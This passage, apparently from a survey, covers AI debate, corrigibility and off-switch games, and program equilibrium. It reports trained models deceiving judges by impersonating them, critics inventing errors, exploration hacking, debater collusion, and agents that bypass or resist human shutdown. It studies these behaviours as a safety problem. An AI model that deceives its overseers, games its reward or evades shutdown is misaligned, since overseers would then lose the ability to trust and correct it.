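- With a second agent that may object, it can settle whether some proposal $x$ survives every objection $y$, written $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$.
- With polynomially many turns, optimal play settles every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

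Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose the first debater claims seven. It must split that total between the two halves of the range, so it claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The second debater knows that the only primes in the upper half are 11 and 13, so it challenges that half. The first debater then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. After two more challenges, it has to make a false claim about a single number, such as that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. For numbers up to $2^{100}$, nobody could check the whole range, but 100 splits still reduce a false total to a false claim about one number. A debater that gives the true count at every split never has to defend a false one, so honesty is its best strategy.

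However, the second debater has to know which half is wrong each time, and this could take more computing power than any real system has. Irving and colleagues therefore present the result as an analogy.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A standard test quickly shows that the product of two very large primes isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but not which. If it challenges one at random, the dishonest debater splits that half in the same way, and so on. The debate almost always ends at a range that contains no factor, so the judge sees a true statement and rewards the dishonest debater.

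Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that people can construct such *obfuscated arguments* on ordinary subjects too. In their physics debates, people served as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could choose a subclaim that was probably true if their answer was right, and about as likely to be true as false if their answer was wrong. They would then argue that the subclaim supported their answer, and repeat the process. Eventually the argument contained enough false assumptions to make a wrong answer easy to defend, although neither debater knew which assumptions were false.

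A judge can't reject all long arguments of this kind, because honest arguments often look the same. In both cases, one debater says that all the steps are probably correct and the other says that at least one is probably wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater could verify with that power.

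Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by designing rules under which an honest debater needs only polynomially many steps to win, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a human can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

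### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, again let the debaters examine only part of an argument, but they no longer require the second debater to find the flaw. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. The *prover* answers a question, and the *estimator* gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
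3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until a subclaim is simple enough for a human to judge.

If there are $d$ levels of subclaims, the prover's expected reward is

$$R = \frac{b}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{s_k\,(c_k - p_k)}{\rho^{\,k}} + s_0\,(h - p_0),$$

and the estimator gets $-R$. Here $b$ is the probability that the estimator first gives to the prover's answer. At each level, $p_k$ is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and $c_k$ is the probability that its estimates for the subclaims imply for the same claim. The prover sets $s_k$ to 1 if it thinks $p_k$ is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last term, $h$ is 1 if the human accepts the final subclaim and 0 otherwise. The number $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is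 to errors. Because the levels count down from $d$ to 0, later rounds carry more weight.

Suppose the prover claims that a drug works, meaning that at least two of three trials support it. In fact, all three do. There is one level of subclaims, and $\rho = 1.5$. An honest estimator gives a probability of 1 to the claim and to each subclaim that a trial supports the drug. If the estimator gives the claim only 0.4, it must either contradict itself in the next step or misjudge the trials.

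| Estimator's probabilities | Prover's reward at the start | For the inconsistency | From the human's verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1, each trial 1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Claim 0.4, each trial 1 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Claim 0.4, each trial 0.6 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

In the last row, the estimator gives a 40% chance that all three trials support the drug and, for each trial, a 20% chance that it alone does. These chances match its estimate of 0.4 for the claim, but they imply a probability of 0.6 that any given trial supports the drug. The prover picks any trial and says that 0.6 is too low, and the human confirms it. The estimator loses more by underestimating a true claim than by telling the truth.

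Suppose a dishonest prover claims that a product of two large primes is itself prime, because none of ten ranges up to its square root contains a factor. The estimator runs the standard primality test and gives the claim a probability of 0. It knows that exactly one range contains a factor but not which, so it gives each range a 0.9 probability of containing none. The prover must pick a range and say whether 0.9 is too low or too high. If it doesn't know where the factor is and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from obfuscation, while an honest prover with a stable argument earns a positive reward.

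### What the theorem guarantees

The first of the main theorem's two parts, *completeness*, concerns honest provers. Suppose that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its breakdown on all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, and that the breakdown is stable on all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions. Then some honest prover earns an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$ against any estimator, however powerful, on at least a fraction $1-2\gamma$ of questions.

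*Soundness* concerns dishonest provers. For every prover $A$, there is an estimator that needs only a limited amount of extra computation and holds $A$'s average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[A \text{ answers correctly}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small margin. A prover that is right 70% of the time therefore earns at most 70% of the honest reward, plus $\eta$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell from the prover's average reward whether training has succeeded. This works only if the estimator is as good as the one in the theorem, because a dishonest prover can earn more against a weaker one.

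The proof constructs the estimator by repeated correction. The procedure starts with uniform probabilities, searches for any test, built from the prover's own abilities, that can tell them from the truth, and adjusts them to pass that test. A regret bound limits the number of corrections, so the final estimator is not much larger than the prover. But each correction requires the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not whether training would find one. The estimator's size also grows as $2^{3q}$ with the number of subclaims $q$ at each level, a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

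*Stability* means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. In the drug example, $\rho$ is 1.5, because reversing the conclusion requires changing at least two of the three trials. If a conclusion needs all three subclaims to be true, $\rho$ is 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that getting a useful training signal takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates, where $d$ is the number of levels. With ten levels, that is about 58 debates for $\rho = 1.5$ and about 59,000 for $\rho = 3$. The method therefore suits arguments that weigh many pieces of evidence much better than mathematical proofs, for which the researchers suggest using proof-checking software.

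A prover may lose even though its answer is true if the only breakdown it can find is unstable. The soundness result doesn't need stability, so this limitation makes the method less useful but not less safe. An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The 2026 version corrects the error by using each subclaim's overall probability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the same notion of stability in another debate protocol.

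A corollary describes the outcome as a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover commits first, because the proof can construct the estimator only for a fixed prover. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers correctly with probability above $1-5\varepsilon$, provided that it can answer all its subclaims on at least $1-\varepsilon/\rho^{\,d+1}$ of questions and its breakdown is stable on at least the same fraction. These conditions are demanding. To guarantee 95% accuracy with ten levels and $\rho = 1.5$, each may fail on only about one question in 8,650.

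Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the corollary weaker than the theorem because the corollary always assumes that the prover can answer its own subclaims. The theorem needs this assumption only for completeness, and its limit on a dishonest prover's reward holds even for questions that no honest prover could break down. They attribute the difference to how they define their terms. For training, they recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always faces something close to a best response.

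### Experiments with trained debaters

Researchers have so far tested simpler debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

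Without a critic, the model learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained with an automatic answer checker instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without a critic and the answer checker's result. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the small gain at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

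The critic didn't become honest, however. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that correct solutions contained errors. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's decisions, although the solver also became more aggressive. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also report that in a study by Wells and colleagues, which used easier problems, debate raised accuracy while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

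In *prover-verifier games*, which are related to debate, developers train a prover to write solutions that a smaller verifier can check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes these games as a single-agent method that rewards clear reasoning rather than the truth of the conclusion.

### Experiments with judges

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model to judge answers to programming and logic problems, without training any of the models. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic raised the judge's score for telling correct answers from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 percentage points, and in the other two it had no effect. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's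 claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation remains a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

People may benefit more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people took part in five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each. In the main experiment, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. When a single model argued for one statement, accuracy didn't improve. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

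Even after the debate, more than two in five human judgments were wrong. Combining people's answers by weighted voting raised accuracy further, to 65.3%, so several judges may be better than one. But these debaters were not trained to win debates, and the mathematics experiments suggest that such training would also make them better at exploiting a judge's mistakes.

### From equilibrium to a safety case

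A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection and returns a research paper. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The argument has four premises:

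1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays well gives mostly correct answers.
3. The model remains mostly correct after deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

Buhl and colleagues don't think that current techniques make this argument strong.

The first premise requires an approximate *global* equilibrium, but gradient training can stop at a local one. Kenton and colleagues compared versions of their solver and critic from nearby points in training. After about 40% of training, neither side was consistently improving, and there was no clear cycling. Both sides came from the same run, though, so this test can't reveal a strategy that neither tried, just as self-play didn't reveal the ring attack on KataGo.

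A model may also deliberately avoid strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want humans to know. One check they propose is to train the estimator further against a frozen prover. But if the estimator is a copy of the prover, it may withhold the same arguments. They say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking robustly, and they regard this as a major gap.

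Collusion between the debaters is a closely related problem. If they care only about the debate reward, they can't both gain by colluding, because the game is zero-sum, and Irving and colleagues note that this holds even over many debates. But if both also want a false research result to get past the judge, both can gain by keeping quiet about its flaw. Training should break such an agreement if a debater sometimes tries exposing the flaw and is rewarded for it, so the defence again depends on exploration.

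The mathematics experiments provide some encouraging evidence. The solver and critic shared one network. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. Training still taught the solver to answer correctly, though the critic kept inventing errors. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a model with misaligned goals might resist training in ways that a prompted model does not.

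To support the second premise, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a procedure too long to carry out, which would expand every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about each one. Debate has to reproduce this procedure's answers, and those answers have to be true. Obfuscated arguments could prevent debate from reproducing the answers. The answers themselves can be false if debaters use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, or if the truth depends on experience that nobody can put into an explicit argument. Judges' random errors should average out over training, but systematic ones will not. The critic's success with long answers came from a systematic error that training quickly exploited. Developers would also need AI models to stand in for human judges, and those models might collude with the debaters.

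To support the third premise, Buhl and colleagues would keep training the model after deployment on debates about its actions. If its error rate rises, the next update should bring it back down. The model could still do harm before that update, so the argument also depends on the fourth premise, that sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can complete in one run.

An average error rate doesn't establish that on its own. An agent with an error rate of 1% might make ten bad decisions in every run of 1,000, or it might behave perfectly in 99 runs and make only bad decisions in the hundredth. Buhl and colleagues would reset the data centre after each run and accept a paper only if it survives several separate debates. If a few bad actions could cause a catastrophe, the third and fourth premises fail, and the developer would need other evidence that the model behaves the same in deployment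 as in training.

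## Can accepting oversight and shutdown be an equilibrium?

Debate and adversarial training can leave flaws in an agent, so people also need to be able to stop it. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed that an agent has an incentive to be corrigible if it knows it may be wrong about what people want.

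### An agent that doubts itself

In the off-switch game, an agent considers an action without knowing how much it is worth to a human. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or let the human either approve the action or switch the agent off. The agent and the human both receive the action's value if it goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \cdot 2 - 0.4 \cdot 3 = 0$ on average, the same as switching off. If the human blocks only bad actions, waiting is worth $0.6 \cdot 2 = 1.2$. With such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because for any belief about the value $u$,

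$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\,0).$$

Blocking only bad actions is also the human's best response to an agent that waits, so deference is a Nash equilibrium.

The argument is weaker if the human makes mistakes. If the agent is certain that the action is worth 2 and the human wrongly blocks it one time in five, waiting is worth only 1.6, so the agent acts. The table gives other cases, in which the human is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions.

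| Agent's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Highest error rate at which the agent still waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) puts it, deference depends on how confident the agent is in its own judgment and in the human's. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give an exact threshold for an agent whose belief about $u$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Their human approves an action with probability $1/(1+e^{-u/\beta})$, so a larger $\beta$ means more random decisions. The agent waits if and only if

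$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

### When the agent's beliefs are the problem

The off-switch game is a simple *assistance game*, in which a human and an agent share a payoff that only the human knows, and the agent learns about it from what the human does. Assistance games are also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* argues that the agent's deference depends on three assumptions: there is only one round, the human is rational, and asking for feedback does not reduce the payoff. A small change to any of these can make the agent stop deferring. For example, suppose the agent has learned from many approvals that the action is good with probability 0.99. Waiting for the human then raises the expected payoff by only 0.03, so the agent stops waiting if asking lowers the payoff by more than that.

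This is harmless if the agent's beliefs are accurate. Ryan Carey objected in 2017 that developers may give the agent a faulty prior. If the prior rules out the value −3, the agent is certain of +2 and acts. Seeing the human reach for the switch wouldn't change this belief, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The agent would conclude that the human was making a mistake. The kind of design error that an off switch is meant to correct can therefore remove the agent's incentive to defer.

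Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in correction, so they see an off switch only as a risk to that goal. Even an agent that correctly aims at human welfare has a reason to influence the few people who control the switch, since it can do this without harming most people. The argument is conceptual, and Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such agents are.

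Deference can also fail when the agent shares the human's goal and neither makes mistakes. Garber and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can happen if each side has private information. Suppose an agent knows which of two programs it is about to run, and the human knows which of two machines it will run on. All four combinations are equally likely, and they have these values:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
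|---|---|---|
| Program A | 3 | −1 |
| Program B | −5 | 3 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the human knows only which machine is in use, not which program. They block the program on machine 1, where the average value is −1, and approve it on machine 2, where the average is 1, for an overall average of 0.5. The agent does better by running program A without asking and waiting only with program B. The human can then infer from the request that the program is B, and approves it only on machine 2. The overall average rises to 1.25, although the agent now bypasses the human half the time.

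Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, notes that, paradoxically, giving the human more information can make the agent less willing to wait. In the example, if the human couldn't see the machine, the agent could do as well as possible by waiting with program A and switching itself off with program B, without ever bypassing the human.

### Making deference the first priority

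Nayebi's solution doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ in descending order:

1. waiting for the human, which scores 1, while acting at once or switching itself off scores −1
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task, which is worth between $-B$ and $B$

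An agent that acts instead of waiting loses $2\alpha_1$. The most it can gain in return is $2\alpha_3$ from truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ from avoiding irreversible effects and $2B\alpha_5$ from the task. It therefore always waits if

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

For $B = 10$, the weights 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy this condition. With these weights, acting loses 86 and can gain at most 85. If the human wrongly blocks a good action one time in five, acting would gain only 0.4, so this agent waits.

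Waiting is best for this agent whatever the human does, so it doesn't need to predict what the human will do. But it also defers to a human who is wrong. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do harm on balance and that a beneficial agent can resist shutdown, so neither property implies the other. To show that his agent benefits people, he has to assume that the human always switches it off when the available evidence suggests that its action would be worse than shutdown.

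Developers would also have to train these utilities into a model. Nayebi bounds the probability of failure by a multiple of the training error. With the weights above and perfect planning, this probability is at most about 9% if the error in the combined utility is no more than 0.01. Larger gaps between the weights would lower the limit. *Corrigibility Transformation* instead proposes converting nearly any goal into a corrigible version by using predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without penalty.

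### Learning when to ask

An agent might also learn when to defer. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) starts with a trained model that proposes an action at each step and is left unchanged. The agent chooses to *play*, which carries out the proposal, or to *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

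The guarantees require this to be a potential game, as routing games are, with a shared function $\Phi$. For every player $i$ and any two of its actions,

$$u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \;=\; \Phi(a_i', a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

In a Markov potential game, the same condition applies to policies and their expected discounted rewards. Any combination of policies that maximises $\Phi$ is a Nash equilibrium, and players who learn independently can reach an approximate equilibrium.

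The players' interests can still conflict. The earlier cache game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, is a potential game in which $\Phi$ is 0 if both agents cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. Each agent's payoff is $\Phi$ plus a term that depends only on the other's action. This term is 3 if the other cooperates and −2 if it defects. If agent 1 switches to defecting while agent 2 cooperates, $\Phi$ rises by 2 but agent 2's extra term falls by 5, so agent 2 loses 3.

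Overman and Bayati's first theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the human's extra term doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing (the *ask-burden assumption*). If the agent gains from this switch in some state, $\Phi$ must rise, so the human can't lose.

The assumption holds if both players receive the same reward, but then the theorem is trivial. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with different rewards, in which oversight always means shutdown. This version assumes that the human values the proposed action at least as highly as the agent does, which excludes an agent that overrates its own plans, the kind that most needs oversight. In an approximate version of the theorem, each player's reward may differ from a shared reward by up to $\kappa$ per step. The human then loses at most $4\kappa/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor. For $\kappa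 = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.99$, this bound is 40.

### What the second theorem leaves open

The second theorem gives both players the same reward. They lose $\lambda$ whenever an unsafe action goes ahead, $c_{\text{ask}}$ whenever the agent asks and $c_{\text{over}}$ whenever the human oversees. The theorem states that if some pairs of policies never lead to an unsafe action, the one with the lowest expected oversight cost is an equilibrium among safe policies. Safe pairs never incur the penalty $\lambda$, so the only way to raise the reward is to lower the oversight cost, and no safe pair has a lower one.

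The proof does not consider a player who switches to an unsafe policy. Suppose skipping a question saves 0.1 but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a penalty of 50. The expected penalty is 0.05, so the agent gains by not asking, and the safe pair is not an equilibrium of the full game.

Overman and Bayati address this in an appendix with a larger penalty. They assume that every unsafe pair of policies causes a violation with probability at least $\eta$, and they require

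$$\lambda > \frac{c_{\text{ask}} + c_{\text{over}}}{(1-\delta)\,\eta}.$$

Every pair that maximises the shared reward is then supposed to be safe, which would also make it an equilibrium of the full game. But the proof doesn't discount the penalty, however late the violation happens. With $\delta = 0.99$, costs of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, and $\eta = 1$, the formula requires $\lambda$ to be above 20. If $\lambda$ is 21, a violation at step 300 reduces the discounted reward by only about 1, while asking and overseeing at every step until then reduces it by about 19. A large enough penalty would still work if the players don't randomise, but it may have to be much larger than the formula's threshold.

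No penalty, however large, removes another equilibrium, in which the agent always plays and the human always trusts. These are the shared rewards for a single step at which the proposed action is certain to be unsafe and $\lambda = 50$:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Overseeing an agent that never asks only adds a cost, as does asking a human who never oversees. The agent gains by asking only if the human oversees with probability above $c_{\text{ask}}$ divided by the expected penalty. This threshold is 0.2% here, so learners who explore at all should find the safe equilibrium. If the action is unsafe only 1% of the time, the threshold rises to 20%, and a human used to a reliable agent might well oversee less often than that.

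In Overman and Bayati's experiments, the players learned to cooperate. For the first experiment, they added lava to the trained model's usual route through a grid world. The human could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the players' rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant receives incomplete instructions, such as a request to give party guests access to a smart lock without saying when the access should end. Two separately trained copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played the agent and the human. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw in 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones.

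The experiment's conditions made the safe equilibrium easy to find. Unsupervised risky steps caused a violation at least 70% of the time, oversight always prevented it, and the prompts told both models to be cautious when an action looked risky. The experiment didn't test oversight by a real person who rarely sees anything go wrong.

### Several agents with one off switch

Agents that would each defer alone may not defer as a group, just as agents that serve their principals perfectly can do badly together. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extended the off-switch game to two agents, including a case where only an agent defending against an attacker has to be corrigible. Agrawal and colleagues study a more general version, in which each agent can act, wait or switch itself off. All agents receive the same payoff, but they may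 hold different beliefs about it. An agent is individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when all the others are off. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and, in every equilibrium where no agent randomizes, no agent strictly prefers another action to waiting.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the payoff is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what each would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a variance of 1. The manager knows the true values but chooses with some randomness ($\beta = 1$). If the other agent is off, each expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so both are individually corrigible. Together, they expect these payoffs:

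| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The only equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes is for both to act, although both expect to do better if both wait. An agent that waits risks the manager running only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. If the manager never erred, waiting would be at least as good as acting whatever the other agent did, so both waiting would be an equilibrium.

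Agrawal and colleagues prove that individual corrigibility guarantees group corrigibility if the agents' contributions add up. The other agent's contribution then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it doesn't affect the choice. In other cases, when agent 2 acts, agent 1's choice depends on its marginal contribution $z = f(u_1,u_2) - u_2$, where $f$ is the payoff if both act. Agent 1 waits only if $z$ meets the single-agent condition. In the advertising example, $z = 0.4u_1 - 0.4u_2$, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. For agent 1 to wait, the mean would have to be at most 0.16, so it acts.

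The agents don't have to disagree for this to happen. Suppose both expect each action to be worth 0.4, with a variance of 1, and acting together adds a bonus of 0.15. On its own, each would wait, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. But if the other acts, an agent's own action adds 0.55 on average, so both acting is an equilibrium. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the guarantee is fragile. That is true in general, but agents whose expected values are well below the threshold can tolerate small departures from additivity. If both expected each action to be worth 0.1, they would still wait with the same bonus.

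Agents with different principals may face a harder problem. In another version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for their governments, each country gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, and a system can expect to do better by waiting only if it thinks the other will wait with probability above 1/3. The systems choose at the same time and can't communicate, so neither can show the other that it will wait.

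## What changes when agents can read each other's code?

Two agents that choose at the same time can't rely on each other's promises, because either agent can break its promise. But AI agents are software, and one program can read another's code before it acts. Unlike a shared signal, reading code can make cooperation stable even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Choosing programs instead of actions

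*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of an action. A computer gives each program the code of the others, runs them all, and takes their outputs as the players' actions. In a *program equilibrium*, no player could earn more by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. It is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, called a *program game* or *open-source game*, in which the players choose programs.

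The idea of program equilibrium predates the term. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit J. V. Howard with introducing it in 1988. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that Howard and Preston McAfee had each already described the program central to Tennenholtz's paper. Ariel Rubinstein also studied the setting in a 1998 book.

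That program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Suppose two companies submit it for a single round of the cache game, in which mutual cooperation earns each agent 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other gets 0. The programs are identical, so both cooperate. If one company submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the deviating company earns at most 1. The punishment comes in the same round as the deviation, so no later round is necessary.

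This equilibrium breaks easily. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the program would defect against a version of itself with one irrelevant change, such as an added comment. Both companies would then earn 1, although their programs follow the same rule. The companies could give their programs a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

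### Cooperating after a proof

Barasz and colleagues describe *FairBot*, a program that decides whether to cooperate by searching for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Without the theorem, one might expect both to search in vain and defect, since each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. Suppose a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of $S$, then $S$ is true". Löb's theorem states that the system can then prove $S$ itself.

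Let $A$ be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, let $B$ be the reverse, and let $\Box$ mean "there is a proof that". The argument has three steps:

1. The programs' code implies $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$, since each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. If there were a proof of "$A$ and $B$", there would be a proof of each part. Both programs would find what they were looking for and cooperate, so $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$.
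3. Step 2 has exactly the form that Löb's theorem requires. The system can therefore prove "$A$ and $B$", both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it still works if one has extra comments or is written in a different programming language. A real program can't search for proofs forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that checks all proofs up to some length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

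Cooperating by default can lead to mutual defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces this program, and the same swap turns the proof that two FairBots cooperate into a proof that two copies of this program defect. Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open problem by showing that when FairBot (which they call DupocBot) meets this program, FairBot defects and the program cooperates.

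FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it earns 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. *PrudentBot*, another program from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and itself.

To check the second condition against FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search would fail. A consistent system of arithmetic can't prove this about its own searches, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses a stronger system. If programs may only consider proofs up to a fixed length, using a stronger system is no longer a simple solution, and Duclaux and colleagues show that some outcomes then depend on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be.

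PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent either. For example, an opponent might cooperate only with programs that don't defect against unconditional cooperators. FairBot would earn 3 against it and PrudentBot only 1.

### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could instead run its opponent and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever acts. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates without running its opponent with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise does what its opponent does against it. When two such programs meet, some simulation in the chain eventually cooperates without starting another, and every program above it copies that action, so both always cooperate. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chain ends after ten runs on average.

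Now suppose one company switches to a program that defects with probability $q$. Oesterheld's program simulates it and so defects with probability $(1-\varepsilon)q$. In the cache game, the company that switched earns

$$3 - (1-3\varepsilon)\,q - (1-\varepsilon)\,q^2,$$

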